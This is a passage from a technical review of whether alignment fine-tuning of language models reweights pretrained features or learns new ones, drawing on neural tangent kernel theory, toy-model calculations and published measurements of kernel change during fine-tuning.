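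*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) divides these cases by whether training makes already reachable behaviour more likely or extends what the model can reach. This is a better division than by method or amount of data. SFT can extend the model's reach if its examples show behaviour that the model would never have produced, and RL may only make reachable behaviour more likely if a strong penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. LIMA's conversational manner looks like the first kind of change, while the mathematics that Hassid and colleagues taught to a random network is plainly the second.

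Refusal is harder to classify as reweighting or new learning. Hassid and colleagues say mathematics and programming are favourable cases for training without pretraining because they need relatively little knowledge of the world. Recognising a dangerous request takes much more, including knowledge of poisons, fraud and how people use them. Safety training on a modest amount of data would therefore have to draw on what the model learned in pretraining, even if it also taught the model something new.

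## What separates lazy training from feature learning in a pretrained network?

To tell whether training changes a network's features, theorists study its weights. A model's outputs and the size of its training set don't show whether fine-tuning changed its features. In the *lazy regime*, a network behaves throughout training like a linear model with fixed features. In the *feature-learning regime*, also called the rich regime, the features change. Theorists first drew this distinction for networks that start from random weights, and its implications are different for networks that start from pretrained weights.

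### The linearised model and its kernel

Let $f(x; w)$ be one output of a network, such as its score for a particular next token, where $x$ is the input and $w$ is the list of all the weights. Training starts at $w_0$. The gradient $\nabla f(x; w_0)$ lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes. For a small enough change in the weights, the network is close to its *linearised model*,

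$$\bar f(x; w) = f(x; w_0) + \nabla f(x; w_0)\cdot(w - w_0).$$

This model is linear in the weights, but it can depend on $x$ in a complicated way because the gradient does. It works like a linear regression in which the entries of the gradient are the explanatory variables, and training changes their coefficients but not the variables themselves.

These gradient features overlap with features in the sense of directions in the activations, but they are not the same. If the last layer computes $f = v \cdot h(x)$, the gradient with respect to $v$ is the vector of final activations $h(x)$. The gradient with respect to the earlier weights adds other functions of $x$, which a linear readout of $h(x)$ may not be able to compute. The output-layer correction that Chen and colleagues trained used only the final activations, so it was lazy by construction. Lazy training of all the layers can also use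 the functions that come from the earlier weights.

Now take one step of gradient descent on a training input $x'$. The weights change by $-\eta\, g\, \nabla f(x'; w_0)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. Putting this into the linearised model shows that the output on any other input $x$ changes by $-\eta\, g\, K(x, x')$, where

$$K(x, x') = \nabla f(x; w_0)\cdot\nabla f(x'; w_0).$$

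Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. If $x$ and $x'$ are two dangerous requests, the kernel measures how much training the model to refuse one also pushes it to refuse the other.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, define lazy training for any starting weights, including pretrained ones. Training must meet two conditions, where $w_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps:

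1. Linearisation. At each step, the output changes by about as much as the gradient predicts: $f(x; w_t) - f(x; w_{t-1}) \approx \nabla f(x; w_{t-1})\cdot(w_t - w_{t-1})$.
2. Fixed features. The gradient stays close to its value before training: $\nabla f(x; w_t) \approx \nabla f(x; w_0)$.

Small steps are usually enough for linearisation, but fixed features are harder to guarantee because many small changes to the gradient can add up to a large one. When both conditions hold, the kernel stays constant, and training the network is equivalent to fitting a regression with that kernel.

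### Why scale controls the regime

Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel of a randomly initialised network stays constant during training as its hidden layers become infinitely wide. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that the underlying cause is scale, and that almost any model can train lazily if its outputs are scaled up enough and start near zero. For a squared loss, they derived a criterion. Training is lazy when

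$$\kappa = \frac{(\text{distance from starting outputs to targets})\times(\text{rate at which the gradient changes})}{(\text{size of the gradient})^2}$$

is much smaller than 1. Multiplying the output by a constant $\alpha$ multiplies the gradient and its rate of change by $\alpha$, so the denominator grows by $\alpha^2$ and $\kappa$ falls roughly as $1/\alpha$. A scaled-up network can reach its targets with a smaller movement of the weights, and a smaller movement leaves the gradient closer to where it began.

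A model with two weights shows the effect exactly. Let $f = u\,v\,x$, and start with $u = v = a$. The gradient is $(vx,\, ux)$, so the kernel is

$$K(x,x') = (u^2 + v^2)\,x x' = 2a^2\,x x'.$$

Suppose training has to raise the output coefficient $uv$ by 1. Gradient descent gives the two weights equal updates, so they stay equal, and $u^2$ and $v^2$ both end at $a^2 + 1$. The kernel becomes $2(a^2+1)\,xx'$, a fractional change of $1/a^2$. The last column of the table shows the result of taking the step that, under the linearised model, should raise $uv$ by exactly 1.

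| Starting weight $a$ | Weight after training | Growth of the kernel | Actual rise in $uv$ from the linearised step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.05 | 1% | 1.0025 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 100% | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 10,000% (a hundredfold) | 26 |

The network, the task and the final improvement are the same in every row. Training is lazy when the starting weights are large, and the linearised model is then almost perfect, but it is useless when they are small.

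In deep networks, the change between lazy training and feature learning is gradual. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) varied the output scale $\alpha$ over 11 orders of magnitude in networks of different widths. The crossover occurred at a scale proportional to one over the square root of the width. The kernel evolved during training when $\alpha$ was below that scale and barely moved when $\alpha$ was well above it.

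### Two definitions of feature learning

*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) defines feature learning as any evolution of the NTK. It adds that other definitions are possible, but that a changing kernel is at least a necessary condition. The two-weight model shows that it is not a sufficient one, because when $a = 0.1$ the kernel grows a hundredfold but the model only ever detects $x$.

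A stricter definition requires the kernel to change *towards the task*, growing most in the directions that help to predict the targets. An example needs at least two inputs. Let $f = u_1 v_1 x_1 + u_2 v_2 x_2$, with all four weights starting at 0.1, and suppose that fitting the target means raising the coefficient of $x_1$ by 1 and leaving that of $x_2$ unchanged. If the two inputs vary independently, the kernel's $x_1$ part ends up 101 times as large as its $x_2$ part. If the weights had started at 10, the ratio would be only 1.01.

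Even this stricter kind of feature learning need not create a feature, since $x_1$ was already available. Bordelon and colleagues describe feature learning in their own model as reweighting the norms of existing features, and this alone nearly doubled the exponent that governs how fast the loss falls on hard tasks. A theorist may therefore report feature learning in a network that has only reweighted its existing features. In the alignment debate, the same result would be evidence for reweighting.

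Hidden activations can also change while the kernel stays constant. In a very wide network each neuron's activation barely changes, but Jacot and colleagues noted that the neurons' collective change is significant. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) confirms this experimentally and argues that the division into lazy and feature-learning regimes may be too simple. If each of $n$ neurons shifts by about $1/\sqrt n$, the squared shifts add up to about 1 however large $n$ is. The whole activation vector has a length of about $\sqrt n$, so the shift shrinks towards zero relative to that length as $n$ grows. Wide networks can therefore change their outputs through many tiny movements while their representation changes little relative to its size.

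### What a pretrained start changes

Lazy training relies on the features a network starts with, and a randomly initialised network often has poor ones. Chizat and colleagues trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A standard ResNet classified 91.0% of the test images correctly, and a linearised one 56.7%. Part of this gap came from slow optimisation, since the linearised network classified only 55.0% of its training images correctly. Lazy training is not always worse, though, even from a random start. Geiger and colleagues found that fully connected networks usually did better in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks did better when they learned features.

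After pretraining, the kernel at $w_0$ already reflects what the network has learned. Malladi and colleagues cite an experiment by Wei and colleagues (2022), who replaced fine-tuning with regression on the pretrained network's kernel. The regression's accuracy came within six percentage points of fine-tuning's on several image recognition tasks.

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, worked out why this can succeed in a linear network. Suppose the pretraining task depends on a single direction in the input. A random start treats all directions equally. Pretraining in the rich regime adds a spike of height $s$ to the kernel along the task's direction, and the spike grows with the strength of feature learning. If fine-tuning then freezes the features and fits only the output layer, the test loss is

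$$(1-\nu)\left[1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{(1+s\nu)^2}\right)\right],$$

where $\nu$ is the number of fine-tuning examples divided by the number of input dimensions (less than 1 here), and $\rho$ is the alignment between the two tasks' directions. A random start gives a loss of $1-\nu$. With one example for every ten dimensions and $s = 90$, the random start leaves a loss of 0.9. The pretrained start leaves 0.009 if the tasks are perfectly aligned, 0.68 if $\rho = 0.5$, and 0.9 again if they are unrelated.

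Lazy fine-tuning can therefore be very powerful. If alignment fine-tuning were lazy, that would be evidence that its features came from pretraining, but it could still change behaviour substantially and reliably. The formula assumes unlimited pretraining data. With limited data, the spike can point partly in the wrong direction, and Lauditi and colleagues found that pretraining can then make the second task harder.

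A pretrained start also affects the numerator of Chizat's criterion. If the base model's outputs are already close to the fine-tuning targets, the weights need not move far and training is more likely to be lazy. By this reasoning, fine-tuning should be less lazy when it reverses a strong tendency in the base model.

### Four fine-tuning regimes

Fine-tuning can also go beyond lazy training and refine the features it inherits. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed this in diagonal linear networks. Such a network multiplies each input $x_d$ by a coefficient $\beta_d$ and adds up the results. It is the two-weight model repeated for every input, except that each coefficient is a difference of two products,

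$$\beta_d = v_d^+ w_d^+ - v_d^- w_d^- ,$$

which lets the coefficients start at zero while the weights do not. The $w$'s are hidden weights and the $v$'s are output weights.

Anguita and colleagues pretrain this network on one task, reset its output weights to a value $\gamma$ so that its output is zero again, and fine-tune it until it fits a second dataset exactly. When there are fewer examples than inputs, many sets of coefficients fit. Their theorem identifies the one that training finds, which is the set with the smallest total penalty $\sum_d q_{k_d}(\beta_d)$, where

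$$q_k(\beta) = \frac{\sqrt k}{4}\left[1 - \sqrt{1 + \frac{4\beta^2}{k}} + \frac{2\beta}{\sqrt k}\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{2\beta}{\sqrt k}\right)\right],$$

$$\sqrt{k_d} = 2c(1+\lambda)\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + (\beta_d^{\text{pre}}/c)^2}\right) + \gamma^2 .$$

Here $\beta_d^{\text{pre}}$ is the coefficient after pretraining, and $c$ is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining. The number $\lambda$, between −1 and 1, is positive if the hidden weights started out larger than the output weights and negative if they started out smaller. The penalty comes from gradient descent from that starting point, not from a term added to the loss.

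When $\beta$ is small compared with $\sqrt k$, the penalty is about $\beta^2/(2\sqrt k)$. Two coefficients of one half then incur half the penalty of a single coefficient of 1, so training spreads the coefficients over many inputs. When $\beta$ is large compared with $\sqrt k$, the penalty grows almost in proportion to $|\beta|$. Spreading them then barely reduces the penalty, and training tends to pick a few inputs. Pretraining affects the penalty through $\sqrt{k_d}$, which is larger for the inputs the pretrained network used, so using them again incurs a smaller penalty.

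For example, when $c = 0.001$, $\lambda = 0$ and $\gamma = 0$, the penalty for a coefficient of 1 is 0.23 on an input to which pretraining gave a coefficient of 1, and 2.95 on an input that pretraining left at zero. The penalty is about 13 times as large for a new feature as for an old one, so the network learns a new feature only if the data strongly support it. With $\lambda = -0.9$, the penalties are 1.05 and 4.11, and the ratio falls to about 4.

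Anguita and colleagues use two measures of the penalty to define four regimes. The *ℓ-order* is the percentage by which the penalty rises when the fine-tuned coefficient rises by 1%. A value of 1 means training favours sparse solutions, which use few inputs, and 2 means it favours spread-out ones. *Pretraining dependence* is the percentage by which the penalty changes when the pretrained coefficient rises by 1%. It is 0 if pretraining makes no difference and −1 if the penalty is inversely proportional to the pretrained coefficient.

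| Regime | ℓ-order | Pretraining dependence | Behaviour in fine-tuning | Task it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Rich, pretraining-independent | 1 | 0 | Picks a few inputs, old or new | Needs a few new features |
| II. Lazy, pretraining-dependent | 2 | −1 | Reuses old features with little change | Needs the same features as pretraining |
| III. Lazy, pretraining-independent | 2 | 0 | Spreads over all inputs and ignores pretraining | Gains nothing from overlap or sparsity |
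| IV. Rich, pretraining-dependent | Between 1 and 2 | Between −1 and 0 | Favours old features and selects among them | Needs a subset of the old features |

An ℓ-order of 1 with a pretraining dependence of −1 would be the best combination for many tasks, but no starting point can produce it. The two measures always add up to between 1 and 2, and these values add up to 0. This is because pretraining affects the penalty only through $k$, which matters less as the penalty approaches plain $|\beta|$. Beyond a certain point, a network can strengthen its preference for old features only by weakening its preference for few features, and vice versa.

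Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, found a version of regime IV called "nested feature selection", in which fine-tuning relies on a sparse subset of the pretrained features. The newer theory shows how the starting weights affect whether fine-tuning enters this regime. In these networks, $\lambda$ changes how the pretrained function is divided between the layers, but not the function itself. Two base networks with identical outputs can therefore respond differently to the same fine-tuning, which is another reason tests on outputs alone cannot settle the dispute.

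Anguita and colleagues then tested whether the same controls matter in nonlinear networks. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 image classes in CIFAR-100, fine-tuned it on the other two, and repeated this for fifty random splits. Shrinking the initial weights of the earlier layers, the counterpart of a negative $\lambda$, improved accuracy after fine-tuning, although the order of the individual settings was not always consistent. As Regime IV predicts, fine-tuning reduced the effective number of dimensions in the final layer's activations, and nearly all those that remained were already present in the pretrained network. Shrinking the weights also helped with a different optimiser, with a 60/40 split of the classes, and when the second task was to recognise house numbers.

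They also pretrained a small transformer on arithmetic modulo 33, 145 and 194. Smaller initial weights in its embedding layer again generally helped in fine-tuning. Moduli that shared no prime factor with the pretraining moduli were noticeably harder, as expected if the network was reusing features tied to those factors. These experiments show that the scale of the initial weights affects fine-tuning in real networks, but they are weaker evidence for the four regimes because the ResNet experiments did not control how many features the tasks needed or shared.

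### Learning a feature that pretraining missed

In a diagonal network, a "new" feature is an input that pretraining ignored. Fine-tuning can start to use it but has no need to construct it. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved that fine-tuning can also construct a feature. Their target is a sum of $m+1$ neurons,

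$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{m+1} \max(0,\; w_i^\star \cdot x),$$

where each direction $w_i^\star$ is one feature of a $d$-dimensional input. The pretrained network has $m$ hidden neurons that match the first $m$ directions exactly, plus a spare neuron with a tiny weight vector in a random direction. Nothing in the network represents the last feature.

The proof relies on training the two layers at different speeds. The output weights adapt so much faster than the hidden weights that they are always at their best values for the current hidden layer. Each neuron's weight vector then keeps a constant length and rotates at a speed inversely proportional to the square of that length, so the tiny spare neuron rotates far faster than the others. In the limit, the old neurons stay fixed while the spare one rotates towards the missing direction. After an initial delay proportional to $m$, the gap between the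 spare neuron's direction and the missing direction shrinks exponentially.

Learning one new feature takes a number of fine-tuning examples proportional to $d$, regardless of the number $m$ of features the network already has. Learning all $m+1$ features from scratch would take a number at least proportional to $md$. This weakens the argument, made by supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis, that fine-tuning changes a model only shallowly if a small dataset is enough. A small dataset can be enough because pretraining supplied every feature, or because it supplied all but one and the fine-tuning data taught the last.

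Boursier and Flammarion compared training methods in a simulation with 20 old features, 500 dimensions and 4,000 examples. Training only the output layer failed to learn the task because it could not add the missing feature. Ordinary fine-tuning, with the same learning rate for every layer, fitted the training data but damaged the old features and did worse on new data. The two-speed method learned the new feature and left the old ones almost intact.

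The theorem requires orthogonal features, a large enough $m$, and a $d$ at least proportional to $m^2$, or the spare neuron may start where training leads it to a wrong solution. It also assumes that the old neurons match the old features exactly. This is an idealisation, but simulations that started from an actually pretrained network gave consistent results.

### From toy models to transformers

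These results put reweighting and feature learning at two ends of a continuum, from giving fixed features new coefficients to building a feature the base model lacked. Across a broad region in between, training reuses old features but also strengthens some, drops others and corrects those that pretraining learned badly. A single run can also treat different features differently. In Boursier and Flammarion's network, the old neurons are frozen while the spare one is transformed. Safety training could likewise leave a model's knowledge of chemistry untouched, strengthen an existing feature for danger, and build a new one for a distinction found only in its developers' policy.

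The definitions carry over to transformers, since any network trained by gradients has a linearised model and a kernel at its pretrained weights. However, developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient, so the standard kernel doesn't describe its steps. Malladi and colleagues derived a replacement kernel that uses the signs of the gradients, but it applies only early in training. They cite a proof that no kernel can describe Adam in general when each step uses a large batch of examples.

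The boundaries between regimes don't carry over to language models. In a diagonal network each feature has its own weights, while a transformer's features share weights across many layers. In Anguita's theory, the output layer is reset and training continues until the error is zero, while alignment fine-tuning normally keeps the output layer and often stops early or penalises movement away from the starting model. The values of $\lambda$ and $c$ aren't known for a base model with billions of parameters, so researchers can't calculate its regime from a formula. The theorems prove that fine-tuning can reuse, refine or create features in simple networks. To find out which of these happens in a language model, researchers have to track its kernel, weights and internal features as it trains.

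## Do language models stay in the lazy regime when they are fine-tuned?

Malladi and colleagues, who defined lazy training for any starting weights, were also the first to test whether a language model meets the definition. On most of their tasks, a small model fine-tuned on a few dozen examples behaved roughly as its kernel predicted. Later studies used larger models and longer training, but few measured the kernel, and none appears to have tracked it throughout the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

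### The founding test

The model was RoBERTa-base, which has roughly 100 million weights and learned in pretraining to fill in blanks in a text. Malladi and colleagues turned 14 classification tasks into blanks to fill. To classify a film review, for instance, they added "It was ___." and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". They fine-tuned on 16 or 64 examples per class, drew five random training sets for each task, and applied three tests:

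- Kernel regression. A regression on the pretrained model's kernel had to reach at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
- Linearisation. They put the fine-tuned weights into the linearised model, which had to recover at least 50% of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- Fixed features. The entries of the kernel had to change by less than 2 on average, relative to their starting values.

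By their count, kernel regression matched fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning was lazy on 8 of those. With 64 examples per class and plain gradient descent, fine-tuning classified 89.7% of film-review sentences correctly and kernel regression 89.2%. On TREC, where the task is to sort questions by type, fine-tuning got 93.2% right and kernel regression 77.8%.

Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and urged readers to look at the underlying numbers. The thresholds are lenient. A linearised model can miss half of the improvement and still pass, and the features count as fixed even if every entry of the kernel nearly triples. In the earlier two-weight model, with both weights starting at 1, the kernel doubles during training and the linearised version recovers 83% of the rise, so the two-weight model would pass both tests. Nearly every task passed the fixed-features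 test, including several that failed on linearisation. "Lazy" here therefore means that the linearised model was a fair approximation, though the kernel may still have changed a good deal.

### Why the prompt matters

The results depended on the prompt. When Malladi and colleagues left out the prompt and added a new output layer instead, kernel regression trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where the gap with a prompt was 3 points.

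They offer a theorem as an explanation. They call a task *natural* if, before any fine-tuning, the slope of the loss with respect to the output shrinks to zero on every example as the network gets wider. For an ordinary classification loss, this means a wide enough pretrained model, given the prompt, already answers correctly with near certainty. If the task is natural and the network meets some technical conditions, fine-tuning with the prompt is lazy in the limit of infinite width. As with Chizat's criterion, the weights hardly need to change if the model starts close to its targets.

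This fits well with the superficial view of alignment, in which the ability comes from pretraining, the prompt brings it out, and training makes small corrections. But the theorem shows that fine-tuning is lazy by assuming that the pretrained model can already do the task, and someone still has to show that a base model can already do what alignment fine-tuning trains it to do.

Whether refusal training meets this condition can depend on the prompt. For a base model that refuses a dangerous request 2% of the time, the slope at the choice to refuse is 0.98 out of a possible 1, far from zero. With URIAL's example exchanges in the prompt, the same model starts much closer to the target, so the same refusal training might be lazier than with a bare chat template.

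DPO can't meet the condition. It compares the model being trained with a reference model, and the two are identical at the start. Every pair of responses therefore begins with a margin of zero, where the slope of the DPO loss with respect to that margin is one half, however well the model already ranks the pair. DPO may still be lazy, but this theorem gives no reason to expect it.

The tasks where kernel regression failed also raise doubts about the explanation. Malladi and colleagues blame awkward prompts. The TREC prompt added only a blank and a colon, and in MNLI and SNLI, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, putting "Maybe" between the sentences made the text ungrammatical. Bad prompts are a plausible cause, but they proposed it after seeing the results, some of which don't fit. RoBERTa did much better than chance on MNLI and SNLI before any fine-tuning, even though kernel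 regression did poorly there. Kernel regression could often match fine-tuning on two similar tasks, QNLI and RTE, where RoBERTa started near chance. Evidently, a model that is already good at a task won't reliably stay in the lazy regime when fine-tuned on it.

### A kernel that grows without turning

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, measured the kernel in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They wanted to use it to choose training data, which works only if the kernel at the start remains a good guide later on. After each pass through the data, they compared the current kernel $K_t$ with the original $K_0$ by their cosine,

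$$\cos(K_t, K_0) = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_t(x_i,x_j)\,K_0(x_i,x_j)}{\|K_t\|\,\|K_0\|},$$

where $\|K\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A cosine of 1 means that the two kernels are identical apart from their overall size.

The size changed during training, but the cosine stayed close to 1. For Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, trained with LoRA on financial, medical, legal and psychological tasks, the cosine mostly stayed above 0.99 for ten passes. When all the weights were trained on financial sentiment, the lowest cosine across four models was 0.985. After 50 passes with Llama at ten times the usual learning rate, it was above 0.998. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "primarily amplifies feature directions established at initialization", which is close to a definition of feature reweighting.

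A kernel can keep a steady direction even when training is not lazy. The two-weight model that starts at 0.1 has a cosine of exactly 1, although its training is far from lazy. But Wang and colleagues prove that a kernel that grows without changing direction trains the model along the same path as a fixed kernel, only at a different speed. Such a model can learn only what its original kernel allowed, so a steady direction may matter more than laziness for the dispute over alignment.

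A cosine of 0.99 between the kernels before and after fine-tuning does not rule out a new feature. Suppose every entry of the kernel starts at 1, so that training on any input changes the model's outputs on all the others equally. Fine-tuning then adds a feature that separates the inputs into two equal groups, raising the entries for pairs in the same group to 1.14 and lowering those for pairs in different groups to 0.86. The cosine between the old and new kernels is 0.99, even though the model can now make a distinction it could not make before.

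Real kernels probably contain a large shared part of this kind. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) found that the final activations for different inputs had average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66 in two models of about 3 billion parameters. Subtracting the shared part before comparing the kernels, which is called centring, would make a new distinction much easier to see.

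Wang and colleagues also used an approximate kernel, because the exact one takes too much computation for models of this size. The approximation uses the gradient of the summed scores of all possible next tokens, and it ranked pairs of inputs in nearly the same order as the exact kernel. However, raising every score by the same amount changes the sum but not the next-token probabilities, so a kernel built on the sum could miss changes in how the model chooses between a refusal and an answer. Llama 3 8B Instruct had also been through alignment fine-tuning before the first measurement, so the measurements don't capture any change that training made to its kernel.

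### Laziness depends on the training setup

The same task can have both a lazy and a non-lazy solution. In one of Malladi and colleagues' experiments, kernel regression sorted news articles by topic about as well as fine-tuning did, so the pretrained gradient features were good enough for the task. Yet fine-tuning with Adam was not lazy. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the learning rate they chose, after searching for the best one, was large enough to take the model out of the lazy regime.

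Developers can also push training towards laziness on purpose. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-w_0\|^2$ for moving away from the pretrained weights. For a squared loss and a sufficiently smooth network, they prove that after training for a time $t$

$$\|w_t - w_0\| \le C\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda},$$

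where $C$ grows with the model's initial error and with how steeply its outputs respond to the weights. Without the penalty the bound is $Ct$, which grows for as long as training lasts. With it, the weights can never move further than $C/\lambda$.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues use this to bound the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of its linearised version. This second bound keeps growing with training time and doesn't fall to zero, however strong the penalty is. A very strong penalty can also hurt performance, because it may keep the model from moving far enough to learn the task. They agree that fine-tuning without the penalty is not always lazy.

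The KL penalty in RLHF restrains the model's outputs but not its weights. The weights can move a long way while the outputs on the training prompts barely change, so a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee lazy training.

The learning rate has a similar influence, and the evidence for this comes from alignment data. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four base models of 1 billion parameters on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations about being helpful and harmless. They measured how far the features had moved by taking the average angle between the main directions of the activations in the base model and those in the fine-tuned model. At the same training loss, higher learning rates had rotated the activations further and done more damage to the model's general abilities.

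Their explanation is that a longer training step produces proportionally more rotation but a less than proportional drop in loss. If doubling the step doubles the rotation but lowers the loss only 1.5 times as much, reaching a given loss with the longer steps takes a third more rotation.

How much fine-tuning changes the features also depends on the base model. Rofin and colleagues estimated each model's *sharpness*, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move, and found that it increases as developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning a sharper model with a fixed learning rate rotates its features more. In SmolLM3 3B, fine-tuning rotated the features by about the same amount from most points in pretraining, but by much more once the pretraining learning rate had begun to fall. The same alignment data could therefore leave the features of one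 base model nearly intact and noticeably change those of another.

Rofin and colleagues describe low learning rates as lazy, but they measured angles, not the kernel. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) show why the difference matters in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They pretrained small transformers on an artificial language with four levels of grammar rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the rules. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules, but they continued to represent a deleted rule in the same way as its permitted synonyms and could still use it when it appeared in the context. Those representations decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

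Luo and colleagues also trained the linearised model. It dropped the lowest-level rules on the same timescale as the full network, but the linear approximation fails for the higher levels, where the output depends on combinations of features. Fine-tuning can therefore leave a representation intact without staying in the lazy regime throughout.

Raising the learning rate sped up the decay of representations more than the change in behaviour. Adam makes each weight's step about as large as the learning rate $\eta$. If the steps keep pointing the same way, a weight moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If their directions are random, it moves about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ for a steady push and to $1/\eta^2$ for random drift. Tripling the learning rate made the models drop the rules about three times as fast, consistent with a steady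 push, but made their representations decay about nine times as fast, consistent with random drift. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the decay without slowing the change in behaviour.

These results agree with Rofin and colleagues' finding that a high learning rate brings more internal change for the same change in behaviour. But the timing differs. Rofin and colleagues saw most of the difference in rotation appear early in training, while Luo and colleagues saw representations hold steady early and decay late. This may be because the two papers measure different things, since activations can rotate while the model still treats two synonyms alike. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in a small English–French model fine-tuned on English alone, but only sometimes in code models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. None of their experiments used DPO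 or reinforcement learning.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Several papers on DPO assume a fixed kernel. *ActiveDPO* (2025), a method for choosing which response pairs people should label, bases this assumption on the theory of very wide networks. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) develops a theory for training only the output layer and tests it on Llama 2 7B in the same way, so the features could not change.

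Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, come closer to a test. With a frozen kernel, DPO becomes a logistic regression in which each pair of responses contributes one fixed gradient feature, and the final update depends mainly on a few hard pairs. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the top tenth of the pairs held 12% of the total training weight after one pass and 52% after three, as the theory predicts. But a network that was learning new features could show the same pattern, because the DPO loss gives less weight to any pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Sasaki and Sato computed the gradient features only at the starting weights, and they note that linearisation "is not guaranteed to hold throughout DPO training".

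*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check is lazy, and that a model learns well when its initial kernel already lines up with the correct answers. This hypothesis is reasonable, given how few tokens such training changes. Tomihari studied reinforcement learning after SFT by splitting the kernel into two terms, one that depends only on the similarity of the final activations and one that depends on how the earlier weights alter those activations. The second term contains the output layer's weights, so the kernel can change as soon as the output layer does. The output layer approached its final values sooner than any other part of the network. However, Tomihari scaled each part's movement to end at 1, so the result shows when the parts changed but not how much.

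### The missing measurement

No published study appears to measure the kernel across a full SFT, DPO or RLHF run starting from a base model. The closest studies each meet only some of these conditions.

| Study | Starting model | Training | What it tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malladi and colleagues | Small base model | Classification, up to 64 examples per class in the main tests | Kernel before and after |
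| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct and three others | Narrow domains | Approximate kernel after each pass |
| Rofin and colleagues | Base models, mostly 1B | SFT on alignment data | Angles between activations |
| Sasaki and Sato | GPT-2 and instruction-tuned models up to 9B | DPO | Gradient features at the start, weight on each pair |
| Tomihari | Models after SFT | Reinforcement learning | Similarity of activations, timing of change in each layer |

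The table gives little basis for calling alignment fine-tuning lazy, because the direct evidence for a stable kernel comes from narrow tasks, which are less demanding than learning to behave as an assistant. Saying that it leaves the lazy regime would be just as premature, because rotated activations don't prove that the kernel has become more aligned with the task.

A decisive experiment would take an open base model through its developers' own recipe, with their learning rates and penalties, and save the weights at regular intervals. For refusal, a suitable output is the log-odds between starting a refusal and starting an answer. Researchers would assemble a fixed set of $n$ prompts, half of which the model should refuse, and include many harmless questions that sound alarming. At each checkpoint they would take one real optimiser step towards refusing a single prompt, record how the log-odds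 change on all the others, restore the weights and repeat. This gives a kernel that reflects what Adam actually does. After centring it to get $\tilde K_t$, they could calculate

$$A_t = \frac{\sum_{ij} y_i\,y_j\,\tilde K_t(x_i,x_j)}{n\,\|\tilde K_t\|},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a prompt that the model should refuse and −1 for one that it should answer. $A_t$ rises towards 1 as the kernel comes to separate the two kinds of prompt and nothing else.

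The researchers would also train the linearised model on the same data and compare its refusals with the real model's on new prompts, especially those that sound alarming but are harmless. Averaging over easy prompts could hide the difference, since retraining only the output layer is enough to make a model refuse plainly dangerous requests. The researchers would use two further runs for comparison instead of choosing thresholds by hand. One would use a strong penalty to hold the weights near their starting values. The other would train the model on the earlier odd-letter rule, for which it probably has no ready-made feature.

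If the linearised model did as well on the hard prompts as the real one and $A_t$ barely moved, alignment fine-tuning would be lazy in the relevant sense, and its gradient features would come from pretraining. If the linearised model failed on those prompts while $A_t$ rose, training would have adapted the kernel to refusal. Even then, we could not tell from the kernel alone whether training had built a new feature for danger or strengthened an old one.

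## Can a straight line in weight space join the base and aligned models?

Tracking the kernel throughout alignment fine-tuning takes saved checkpoints and a lot of computation. Researchers can run another test with less computation and only two finished models, by measuring the loss along a straight line between the models' weights. Because several developers publish both the base and aligned versions of a model, this test can cover all of alignment fine-tuning, though researchers learn less from it about how the training worked.

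### Measuring the barrier

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the base model and $\theta_1$ those of the aligned model. The points on the line between them are

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

If $L$ is the loss on some fixed dataset, the *loss barrier* is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its two ends:

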